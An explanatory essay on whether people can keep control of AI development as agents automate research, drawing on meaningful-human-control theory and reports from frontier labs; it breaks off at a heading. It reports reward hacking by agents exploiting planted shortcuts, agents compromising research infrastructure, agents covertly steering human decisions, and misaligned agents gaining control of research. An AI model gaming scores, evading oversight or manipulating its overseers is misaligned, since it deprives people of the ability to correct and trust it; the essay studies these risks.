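# Can Human Control over the Course of AI Development Be Preserved Against Automated Optimisation?

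## How AI is developed, and what optimises it

Artificial intelligence (AI) development means designing, training, testing and releasing AI systems. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable current systems and are called frontier developers. Their choices, together with those of investors, customers and governments, determine the trajectory of AI development, meaning which systems get built, in what order, how fast and for what purposes.

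Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that people drove every step of AI development for most of the field's history. Much of an AI system is now shaped by automated optimisation, meaning any process that repeatedly generates variants and keeps those that score better on some measure, without a person choosing each step. Training optimises the numbers inside a model this way, and AI systems increasingly optimise the code and methods used to build the next model. Competition among firms and states has a similar but slower effect on the developers themselves. Whether people can still direct AI development depends partly on where they make decisions in each of these processes.

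### From research idea to released model

A language model, the kind of system at the centre of current AI, is a large mathematical function that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The economist Maximilian Kasy estimates in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI* (2025) that the leading models had on the order of 100 billion parameters.

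Work on a new model starts with people choosing a research direction. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company believes it could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort, but has put automating AI research first. Researchers then design a possible improvement, write tests to judge it, build the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a core training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes these stages and notes that a failure at any of them can hold up the rest. Agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer, now do a good deal of this work, but researchers still judge which results to pursue.

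The large training run, or pre-training, comes next. Somebody has to commit the chips, set the model's size and choose the data, but Pachocki describes OpenAI's large runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who launched them. Further training, or post-training, then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant, and the developer decides what counts as a good answer. Testers examine the result for useful skills, dangerous skills and misbehaviour, and managers decide whether the evidence is good enough to continue.

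A company's staff usually use a new model internally before its public release. Internal use gets less attention than release, but it is when the model can begin to help build its successor, and people decide what access to give it. The last decision is whether to release the model at all, to whom, and with what safeguards.

The real process is less orderly. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, tries to list everything that AI researchers do. It groups more than sixty tasks under six headings (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) rather than by stage of training, because work such as writing code for experiments recurs at every stage. The headings also make it easier to see where people remain involved. By OpenAI's account, high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents produce, and people still "decide whether to scale, pause,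 or deploy systems". Anthropic similarly says that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Both companies are describing themselves, though the agreement between two rivals lends their accounts some support.

### Training: lowering an error, raising a reward

The underlying procedure is gradient descent, which a model with one parameter can illustrate. The model predicts an answer by multiplying its input x by a parameter w. One training example has x = 2 and a correct answer of 6, and w starts at 1.

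- The model predicts 1 × 2 = 2. That is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16.
- The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × x × (prediction − answer) = 2 × 2 × (−4) = −16. A negative slope means that a larger w would give a smaller error.
- The procedure moves w against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new value is 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.
- The prediction is now 3.6 and the squared error 5.76.

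Further steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero. A person chose the error measure, the data and the step size, but not the value 1.8.

Pre-training applies the same step to all the parameters at once, over an enormous amount of text. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the word that came next. It is about 2.3 if the model gave that word a 10% chance, and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. Post-training often uses reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer assigns each attempt a reward, and the procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may use human ratings, the known answer to a mathematics problem, or another AI system that compares the attempt with a written specification.

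Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed". To a first approximation, he says, a model is the product of one simple optimisation step, repeated many times with a vast amount of computing power. Researchers can identify small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe how the whole works. The developer sets the measure of error or reward, and the optimisation procedure selects whatever internal mechanisms lower that error or raise that reward.

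That machinery may not match what the developer wanted. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what its developers or users intend. A reward only approximates that intent; for example, a rater can approve an answer that is persuasive but wrong. Pachocki reports that current methods improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. He also describes a more troubling failure, in which a model that begins with well-intentioned reasoning can learn to bend it towards whatever achieves the goal, given enough training on very hard objectives.

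Kasy thinks this concern with badly measured objectives misses the main issue. On his account, applications of AI usually cause controversy because somebody chose an objective that other people reject, and the system pursued it quite successfully. Whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy chooses the objective. The two complaints are compatible, but they call for different remedies. Better measurement would help developers get what they intend, but it wouldn't help people who object to that intention.

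### Automated research: propose, test, keep

Automated AI research, in which AI agents carry out research and engineering on AI systems, moves the search from a model's parameters to the code and methods used to build models. An early and well-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts. The generator, a language model, writes altered versions of some of the better programs found so far. The evaluator, ordinary code that the user typically supplies, runs each new program and scores it. High-scoring programs become the parents of the next generation.

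One example is the search for a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of length four. The score is the number of links, minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. AlphaEvolve can look for programs that build such a network or for programs that search for one. In the second case, it is selecting among search methods.

Google has used the same loop to improve its own infrastructure. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the system found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made that operation 23% faster and cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main family of models, by 1%. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. In a second *AlphaEvolve* announcement (2026), the company called the system a core component of its infrastructure and a regular tool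 for designing its next AI chips.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it has helped to train its own components. This is a small instance of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, generation after generation. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could build even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in training time is far from an intelligence explosion, and people chose what the system should optimise.

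They also wrote the measure, which can be the hard part. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts working with AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead the system to valid solutions. The difference is probably because most of Georgiev and colleagues' problems already came down to a number that mathematicians wanted to raise or lower. Few things that people want from AI research are already defined that way.

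If a candidate can score well without doing the task, the search tends to find a way to do so. AI researchers call this reward hacking, and Georgiev and colleagues, who observed it, call it a "cheating phenomenon". For example, if an evaluator is meant to require that a function be positive everywhere but checks only a finite set of points, a candidate can pass while dipping below zero between them.

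*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents exploit shortcuts when doing machine-learning work. The experimenters gave seven agents, built on models from early 2026, three prediction tasks that each contained a shortcut, and told them to raise a public test score. In one task, records from the same source appeared in both the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. This shortcut was useless on a hidden test with new sources. Agents exploited the shortcuts in 57.1% of runs, and explicitly telling them not to lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. In most runs where an agent cheated, it mentioned the shortcut or questioned the method in its own record. Because the experimenters planted the shortcuts, the figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary research.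 It does show that a rising score is weak evidence of progress unless someone holds back a test that the agent cannot see.

A flaw in one optimisation process can also pass into another. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) points out that the automatic scorers used to grade research agents also provide rewards for training them. Training therefore reinforces any trick for scoring well that nobody catches.

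### Competition: keeping what wins

Developers compete by trying different products and research directions. Customers, investors and governments reward some of them, and the winners gain the revenue, capital or political backing to train the next model. This process resembles training only loosely, since people inside each firm deliberate over every large decision. But nobody chooses the overall outcome. The criteria for success aren't written down in an evaluator that anyone can inspect, and no single participant can change them.

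Competition influences which research AI developers pursue. Pachocki, a senior scientist at OpenAI, writes that the company came to organise its research around a few directions that improve with more computing power because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He gives the same reason for its present focus on recursive self-improvement, but does not think the field as a whole should greatly accelerate the research, especially in the short term. According to Kasy, once researchers had established that adding data and computing power steadily improves prediction, though with diminishing returns, firms scrambled for both, and non-commercial laboratories could no longer keep up.

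Commercial success in AI may depend little on the quality of the research. Jenny Xiao, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, argues in The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) that OpenAI's advantage has moved from research to the habits of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Popularity is a reasonable measure of what users like, but it does not account for harm to people who are not customers, or for whether development is moving faster than the public wants. Competition between states, which rewards national power rather than sales, also leaves these concerns out.

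### One system, one developer, the whole trajectory

"Human control of AI" can refer to control at three levels. Control of a single AI system means that the people responsible for it can correct it and shut it down. This requires oversight, which is the ability to see what AI systems are doing, judge it and intervene. Control of a developer's research process means that people in the company decide what it investigates, what goes into the next model and when to stop. Control of the trajectory means that people collectively, through governments, agreements or other means, can decide where AI development as a whole goes and how fast. Control at any level may be nominal or meaningful. It is meaningful when it is strong enough that outcomes respond to human reasons and can be traced to responsible people.

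Controlling AI development at one level does not ensure control at the next. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August, OpenAI confined one of these models, Astra, to more secure environments after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The computing power going to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2% the following week, but growth in work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI had restrained Astra as intended, while its research as a whole used nearly as much computing power as before.

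Similarly, Anthropic observes that a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that doing so would mainly change who leads the field.

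## What meaningful human control requires

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. According to the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, coined it in 2013. The UK government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) objected that this promise ruled out very little, because even a fully autonomous weapon is under human control in the sense that somebody sets its mission. Adding "meaningful" changed the question from whether a person was involved to what that person knew and could do.

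Article 36 listed three requirements. The people behind an attack must have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack, because a single authorisation can't cover a series of attacks that each need fresh judgement. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must amount to more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

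The idea of meaningful human control spread quickly. Delegations from 87 countries attended the first United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, and it was a major theme there, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Weapon Systems International Law and Meaningful Human Control*. Turning it into law has been much slower. The UN's expert group now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and Wood thinks this is probably because some states found the older term too political. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026 states gave the group two years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

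### Tracking and tracing

The most influential theory of meaningful human control comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They began with the older question of how much control a person must have over an action to be responsible for it. They adapted an answer from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that the process behind the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. For example, a man with agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go outside and help a stranger, but fear keeps him indoors. His behaviour comes from his own mind, but it doesn't respond to the reasons he recognises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same standard to people who act through machines.

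Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. "System" here means a device together with the people and institutions around it. If the reasons or facts had been different, the system would have to have behaved differently, and in the right way. Good results alone are not enough. In one well-known case, an image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. It gave the right answers, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. The BAITBENCH agents that exploited shortcuts similarly relied on a substitute for what they were supposed to track.

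The relevant reasons may be those of designers, legislators or other people along the chain, not just the operator. A car that won't exceed the speed limit can therefore satisfy the condition even when its driver wants to go faster. The reasons also don't have to be good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, so they call such control necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

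The tracing condition requires that outcomes lead back to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it. That person may have acted much earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but was responsible for deciding to drink. Aircraft are more complicated, because pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. A pilot who neglected to check the system before the flight may be responsible if it then prevents her from avoiding a collision. If she did check it, the responsibility may lie with engineers or inspectors. The worry is that each of these people may have reasonably relied on the others while none of them understood the whole system.

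### Control without a switch, and a switch without control

Neither condition requires a person to operate the system while it runs. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with classical engineering, which focuses on the causal link between controller and machine. Tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, however the two are causally linked.

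Wood gives the example of an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. The people deploying it can keep it away from farmland, or use it only at night when farmers are indoors. They cannot intervene after launch, but they have already excluded most of the ways it could go wrong. Wood therefore rejects the demand for live control over each attack. That demand would also rule out anti-missile defences that already work without such control.

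Wood also disputes the tracking condition. Suppose a smart thermostat learns what its owner finds comfortable. The owner puts on a thick sweater, the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers as a result. The thermostat did not respond to the moral reason to keep the room warm, yet Wood thinks it was clearly under the control of the owner, who forgot about the colleague. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the owner is part of the system, and that the system as a whole did fail to respond. On either view, somebody has to know in advance where the device will go wrong. That is realistic for a thermostat or a weapon with familiar sensors. Wood excludes systems that keep learning after deployment. His argument fits automated AI research less well, because the purpose of that research is to find things nobody foresaw.

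Having a person present who can intervene may achieve very little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that this person may lack the information to intervene sensibly, or may control only a minor part of the process. Some people in this position also have no real options. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on causes the outcome without deciding it.

### Four properties to design for

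Engineers have found the theory hard to apply. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, complains that it still gives too little explicit guidance for safety-critical systems. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, had tried to close this gap with four properties that designers can work towards:

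- The system has an explicit domain of use, with moral as well as technical boundaries, and stays inside it. A hammer can injure a person, but that is not an acceptable use of it. In AI research, the boundaries might allow agents to rewrite training code but not the tests that judge the result.
- People and AI agents have compatible pictures of the task, their roles and each other's limits. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes that the software is steering while the software treats the driver as in charge.
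- People's ability and authority match their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for what they have no authority over, or have authority over what they are unable to control.
- Explicit links connect what the AI agents do to decisions by people who know that they are responsible. When making a decision, a person should be aware of its moral weight. After an accident, an investigator should be able to work back from the outcome to the decisions that led to it.

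The third property explains what is wrong with many approval procedures. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues describe a manager who has the final say over hiring but only signs off on the software's recommendations. The manager has full authority but little ability to use it, because the manager takes no part in the assessment. All four properties come in degrees, but Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider a system that completely lacks any one of them to be outside meaningful human control. They do not claim that having all four guarantees such control.

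### When reasons do not settle the matter

Tracking and tracing seem to assume that human reasons determine an answer. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that they often don't. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they aren't exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law should decide the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. More information or computing power would not necessarily settle it.

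This creates a problem for tracking, because a system may respond to every relevant reason and still have several acceptable options. Kozlovski imagines software that advises an officer on how to deal with mutinous soldiers. The officer has to weigh justice against expedience, and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a numerical weight and calculate the best punishment, but the weights would be made up. Moral boundaries on the system's use would rule out some options but wouldn't settle which of the rest to choose. Limiting the system to good reasons doesn't help, since the conflict is often between good reasons.

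Tracing is also difficult. Suppose a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, and gives A's younger age as the reason. If other considerations favoured B, the doctor can't tell from this explanation why A's age should outweigh them. She can't properly answer for the decision unless she knows what trade-off the system made.

Kozlovski discusses several replies but leaves open whether any of them successfully defends the theory. Designers could replace a vague criterion with a precise one, but the resulting answer would be somewhat arbitrary. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a person can create a new reason to choose an option by committing to it. Others would have the system make no recommendation in such cases, though a system that did this too often would be of little use.

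Chang's reply seems to work best combined with abstention, where the system identifies a choice that reasons leave open and a person makes the commitment. OpenAI's decision to prioritise automating AI research over improving its models' mathematics may be such a choice. People at the company made it and can answer for it. If research agents had settled the question by default, they might not have gone against anyone's reasons, but nobody would have chosen the direction. Much of the theory therefore survives Kozlovski's objection, which also helps to identify the decisions people have most reason to keep for themselves.

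### Control as setting and achieving goals

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals can't be things that would happen anyway, so nobody controls the sunrise, and success can't be a matter of luck, so a lottery winner doesn't control the draw. On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court and it can no longer do its job.

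Control also depends on whose goals are in question, and at what level. A delivery company can control when its parcels arrive without controlling how each driver handles the truck. Nobody has absolute control, because any plan can fail and any large organisation has to delegate. Chin and colleagues set out four requirements for having control at all:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals, and to reset them when they fail or stop making sense.
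- There must be a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The effects of each intervention then feed into the next round of sensing.
- The means of control must have requisite variety, meaning enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way.
- The goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with the goals of the whole. The delivery company might offer its drivers a bonus for arriving on time.

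The last two requirements often conflict. Drivers with more discretion can solve more problems on the road, but they also have more ways to depart from what the company wants.

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published his idea of requisite variety in 1956. Suppose that, without heating, a room would be 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 degrees below its target temperature, depending on the weather. The heater can add only certain fixed amounts of warmth, and somebody always picks the best setting that doesn't overheat the room.

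| Heater settings (degrees added) | Possible results (degrees below target) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| 0, 6 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 0, 4, 8 | 0, 2 |
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0 |

Two settings leave 6 ÷ 2 = 3 possible results, and three leave 6 ÷ 3 = 2. More generally, if different disturbances always lead to different results under the same response, the number of possible results is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Choosing better among the existing settings can't lower this minimum. The room needs more settings, milder weather or a less demanding target. For example, three settings are enough if 2 degrees too cold is acceptable.

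Variety also has a time dimension, since a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that its owner has set never to run at full power is, in practice, a weaker heater. Similarly, a regulator gains little from a legal power it would never use.

### A director and a weekly summary

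In a hypothetical AI laboratory, agents choose and run 400 experiments a week. Every Friday they send the director a summary recommending 20 changes to the code for the next model, which she approves or rejects as a package. So far she has approved every package, and the models have kept improving.

Her signature doesn't show that the laboratory tracks her reasons. Suppose she becomes worried about methods that make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. If she tells the agents and they stop recommending such methods, even ones that raise the test score, then the laboratory is tracking her reasons on this point. It isn't if the agents still select by score alone, even if results steadily improve. She could test this by planting a high-scoring change that uses such a method and checking whether it appears in her summary.

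Tracing depends on whether the director understands the agents' abilities and weaknesses well enough to answer for their work. She is unlikely to learn this from a list of successful changes. Some of the responsibility may then belong to the executives who designed the procedure, much as engineers may share responsibility with a pilot for an accident. But if the executives assumed that the director was checking the experiments, and she assumed that the agents' own tests were doing so, nobody has the understanding that tracing requires. The summary should also include promising directions that the agents dropped, because otherwise she may never learn that there was a choice to make.

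The faults are different on the goal-setting account. The director can set goals, but she can reconsider them only once a week, after 400 more experiments. She also learns what the laboratory is doing from a summary that its agents wrote. If training rewarded the agents for winning approval, their sub-goal may be to write a persuasive summary rather than an accurate one.

Her most obvious problem is a lack of variety. Each of the 20 changes may be sound or unsound, which makes 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible combinations, and she can only approve or reject the whole package. Rejecting it blocks the good changes along with the bad, so she can stop the laboratory's work but can't really steer it. Ruling on each change separately would give her as many responses as there are combinations. This would help only if she could tell the good changes from the bad, and how well human reviewers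 can do that needs to be tested by experiment.

The two accounts can also differ on whether people have control. Suppose the agents reliably produce the safe and capable models the laboratory wants, though nobody there understands how. Chin and colleagues would probably say that the laboratory controls whether it reaches that goal, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would say that it lacks meaningful human control, since the outcome can't be traced to anyone with the right understanding.

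Suppose instead that the director understands the work thoroughly, the agents respond to her reasons, and she decides to slow down so that society has more time to adapt. A competitor carries on, and the field advances at the same pace. Her laboratory satisfies the tracking and tracing conditions, but she has not achieved her goal. Control over the course of AI development requires responsible people who also have the power to achieve their goals.

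### A checklist for the trajectory

Calvert describes control over a self-driving car as extending from the driver to designers, regulators and society, who influence the car less directly by changing its design and the rules it must follow. The course of AI development has many such distant controllers but no single driver. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn of a "problem of many hands", in which responsibility is unclear because many people contributed to a decision. Some philosophers doubt that human control is desirable, but for anyone who wants it, the two accounts suggest four questions.

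- Who can set the direction? Some person or body has to be able to choose among possible paths, including slower ones, and to revise the choice later. A widely shared wish is not enough. The Red Cross counted 163 states behind a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, but the weapons convention works by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames some states for using that rule to block progress. Where reasons leave the direction open, people need to make the choice themselves instead of letting a test score or a sales figure make it by default.
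- Who can see where development is going? Decision-makers need to know what developers are building, how much of the work AI agents are doing and which alternatives they have abandoned. They need this early enough to act on it, and at least some of it should come from sources other than the agents and companies under review.
- Who can change the direction? This takes a range of responses, such as limits on particular capabilities, uses or rates of progress, as well as the expertise to choose among them. A regulator with legal powers but no technical staff is in much the same position as the manager who signs off on hiring recommendations. An engineer who understands the danger but has no say in the decision lacks authority instead.
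- Who can stop it? Shutting down one model is not enough, because work on others can grow in its place, as it did when OpenAI restricted Astra. A stop on the whole trajectory would have to cover such substitutes, both within a company and among its rivals. The people with the power to order it would also have to be willing to use it while a competitor might be gaining ground.

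## The view that automated research will outrun its overseers

A developer could lose control of its own research without ever deciding to give it up. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, use the word "handoff" for the transfer of work, review and finally decisions in AI research from people to AI agents. They belong to Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and they see a significant chance that a frontier developer will eventually hand its research process to a misaligned agent without knowing it. Their argument runs as follows:

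1. Developers delegate research to AI agents because this makes it faster.
2. Once agents have sped up most of the work, the steps that people still perform become the bottleneck.
3. Developers are under competitive pressure, so they hand over those steps too, until agents review the work and make the decisions.
4. Developers cannot guarantee that the agents are aligned.
5. Control of the research process may therefore pass, without anyone noticing, to systems with other aims.

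Pistillo and colleagues think the danger could begin with today's agents, so the argument does not depend on an intelligence explosion. They think faster progress would make the danger worse by leaving people less time to notice and respond.

Others hold this view with varying confidence. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) present the loss of oversight as a serious possibility rather than a forecast. They warn that as people take less part in research, they may lose the opportunity and expertise to find problems. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It also includes Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who both help to run companies that are delegating this research to AI.

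In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Piper (2026) goes further, describing shrinking human oversight as something the companies intend. OpenAI would dispute this, since it says its automated researcher should work under human supervision. The disagreement is partly about what counts as supervision. Piper expects it to consist largely of reading AI-written reports on experiments that agents ran, because there will be too many agents for people to follow.

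### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues divide the handoff into three stages. In the first, agents write research code, prepare training data and supply the rewards used in training. In the second, agents review what other agents do, checking for harmful behaviour and poor quality. In the third, agents decide which questions to investigate and whether to take steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, releasing a model or relaxing the monitoring of agents.

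Each stage removes a way of correcting mistakes. When people review the work, they can catch an agent's bad code. If agents review it, people can still refuse to use the result, but they depend on the agents' account of it. Once agents choose the research questions, people may no longer know which goals the laboratory is pursuing, or why. The director with the weekly summary had already delegated execution and most of the review.

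### How far delegation has gone

Automation has gone furthest in execution. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% by May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues put the share at more than 90% by November. The May figure is the share of lines merged into production that the company can attribute to Claude. It is probably a little low, because the attribution has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. But it measures only volume, so a routine line counts as much as one that changes how a model learns, regardless of who decided that the line was needed.

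OpenAI instead counts working time. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so agents ran for a total of 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this total includes parallel agents and any subagents they launch. OpenAI's figure for October was 5.7, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes this as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, so the two figures may not be comparable.

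Running time is also a poor measure of results, since an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds a full workday to the total. Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor training runs but only 25% of those to write the code that serves models to users.

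A third measure is meant to show who directs the work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced it in September 2026. The company rated its research from internal records such as Slack messages, using Epoch AI's scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached level 5. Chan and colleagues date the start of the rise to March.

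The 26% figure doesn't support the conclusion in Pistillo and colleagues' summary that safety assessments and deployment decisions are increasingly passing to agents. At level 4, a person still supervises the agent, corrects its course and approves the result. People have stopped directing many of the details, which is a large change in six months, but they may still make the decisions. However, the figure is an average, so agents could still lead every task in a particular line of research.

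Pistillo and colleagues agree that decisions are the stage least delegated to agents. Agents already do most of the review, and people check well under 0.01% of agent activity, but senior staff still make the largest decisions. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pre-training researchers also credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. But for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

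Anthropic's experiments suggest that agents are better at choosing steps within a problem than at choosing the problem. In one project, agents investigated how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

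Anthropic also took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unproductive path and asked its models to suggest a next step. An AI judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. But where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, also found limits when it examined Anthropic's research from the inside. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR concluded that AI mainly assists researchers and can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can do little to check this conclusion.

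Pistillo and colleagues write that developers expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028, but the statements they cite are weaker. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Clark, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), puts the chance that a model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, but this is one person's estimate of what AI will be able to do. Companies could have such a system and still keep the authority to start, stop or release its work.

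### Why the remaining human steps come under pressure

The reason to expect further delegation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under it, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If people keep a share h of the work and agents do the rest s times faster, the whole process runs 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s) times faster.

Suppose a project would take people ten days, and agents take over eight days' worth of the work and do it ten times faster. The agents' part then takes 0.8 days, and the remaining two days of human work bring the total to 2.8 days, which is 3.6 times faster than before. People do only 20% of the original work, but their part takes up 71% of the new total time. If agents took over half of the remaining human work as well, the speed-up would rise to 5.3.

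| Share of work that people hold | Days needed (people + agents) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 + 0.6 = 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 3 + 0.7 = 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 2 + 0.8 = 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 0% | 0 + 1 = 1 | 10 |

Each step down the table saves the same 0.9 days, which is a fifth of a project that takes 4.6 days but almost half of one that takes 1.9. The less work people hold, the larger the share of the remaining time a developer saves by automating the next piece. Faster agents don't reduce the incentive to automate, because if people keep 20% of the work, the project can never run more than five times faster, however quick the agents become.

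Developers have already met this problem. Anthropic says human code review became a new bottleneck as the volume of code grew. Pistillo and colleagues also cite the company's statement that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input. They expect competition to add to the pressure, because developers believe an early lead in automated research could become permanent.

Still, the calculation treats human work only as a delay. Suppose that cutting it from two days to one causes a third of attempts to fail and start over. The average project then needs 1.5 attempts of 1.9 days each, or 2.85 days, so the developer has gained almost nothing over the original 2.9. This gives companies a selfish reason to keep reviewers, but only to catch errors they would eventually notice. A hidden flaw in the next model's values would not cause an attempt to fail, so it would not reduce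 the time saved.

By this calculation, developers also have less reason to automate the largest decisions than everyday review, because those decisions take up so little of the work. If people keep only 1% of the work and agents do the rest ten times faster, the whole process runs 9.2 times faster instead of ten, a small loss of speed in return for control over what the company trains and releases. If agents are a hundred times faster, though, keeping that 1% would halve the overall speed. Training runs also cause delay. Chan and colleagues note that large ones can take three months or more, and a week of deliberation beforehand would add only about 8% to a three-month run. For now, then, developers could have people make the most important decisions without slowing research much.

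Having people formally make the decisions may not be enough to keep them in control. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86% of the time. The result is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen it anyway, but it illustrates how an agent could influence a decision that a person officially makes.

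### The misalignment cycle

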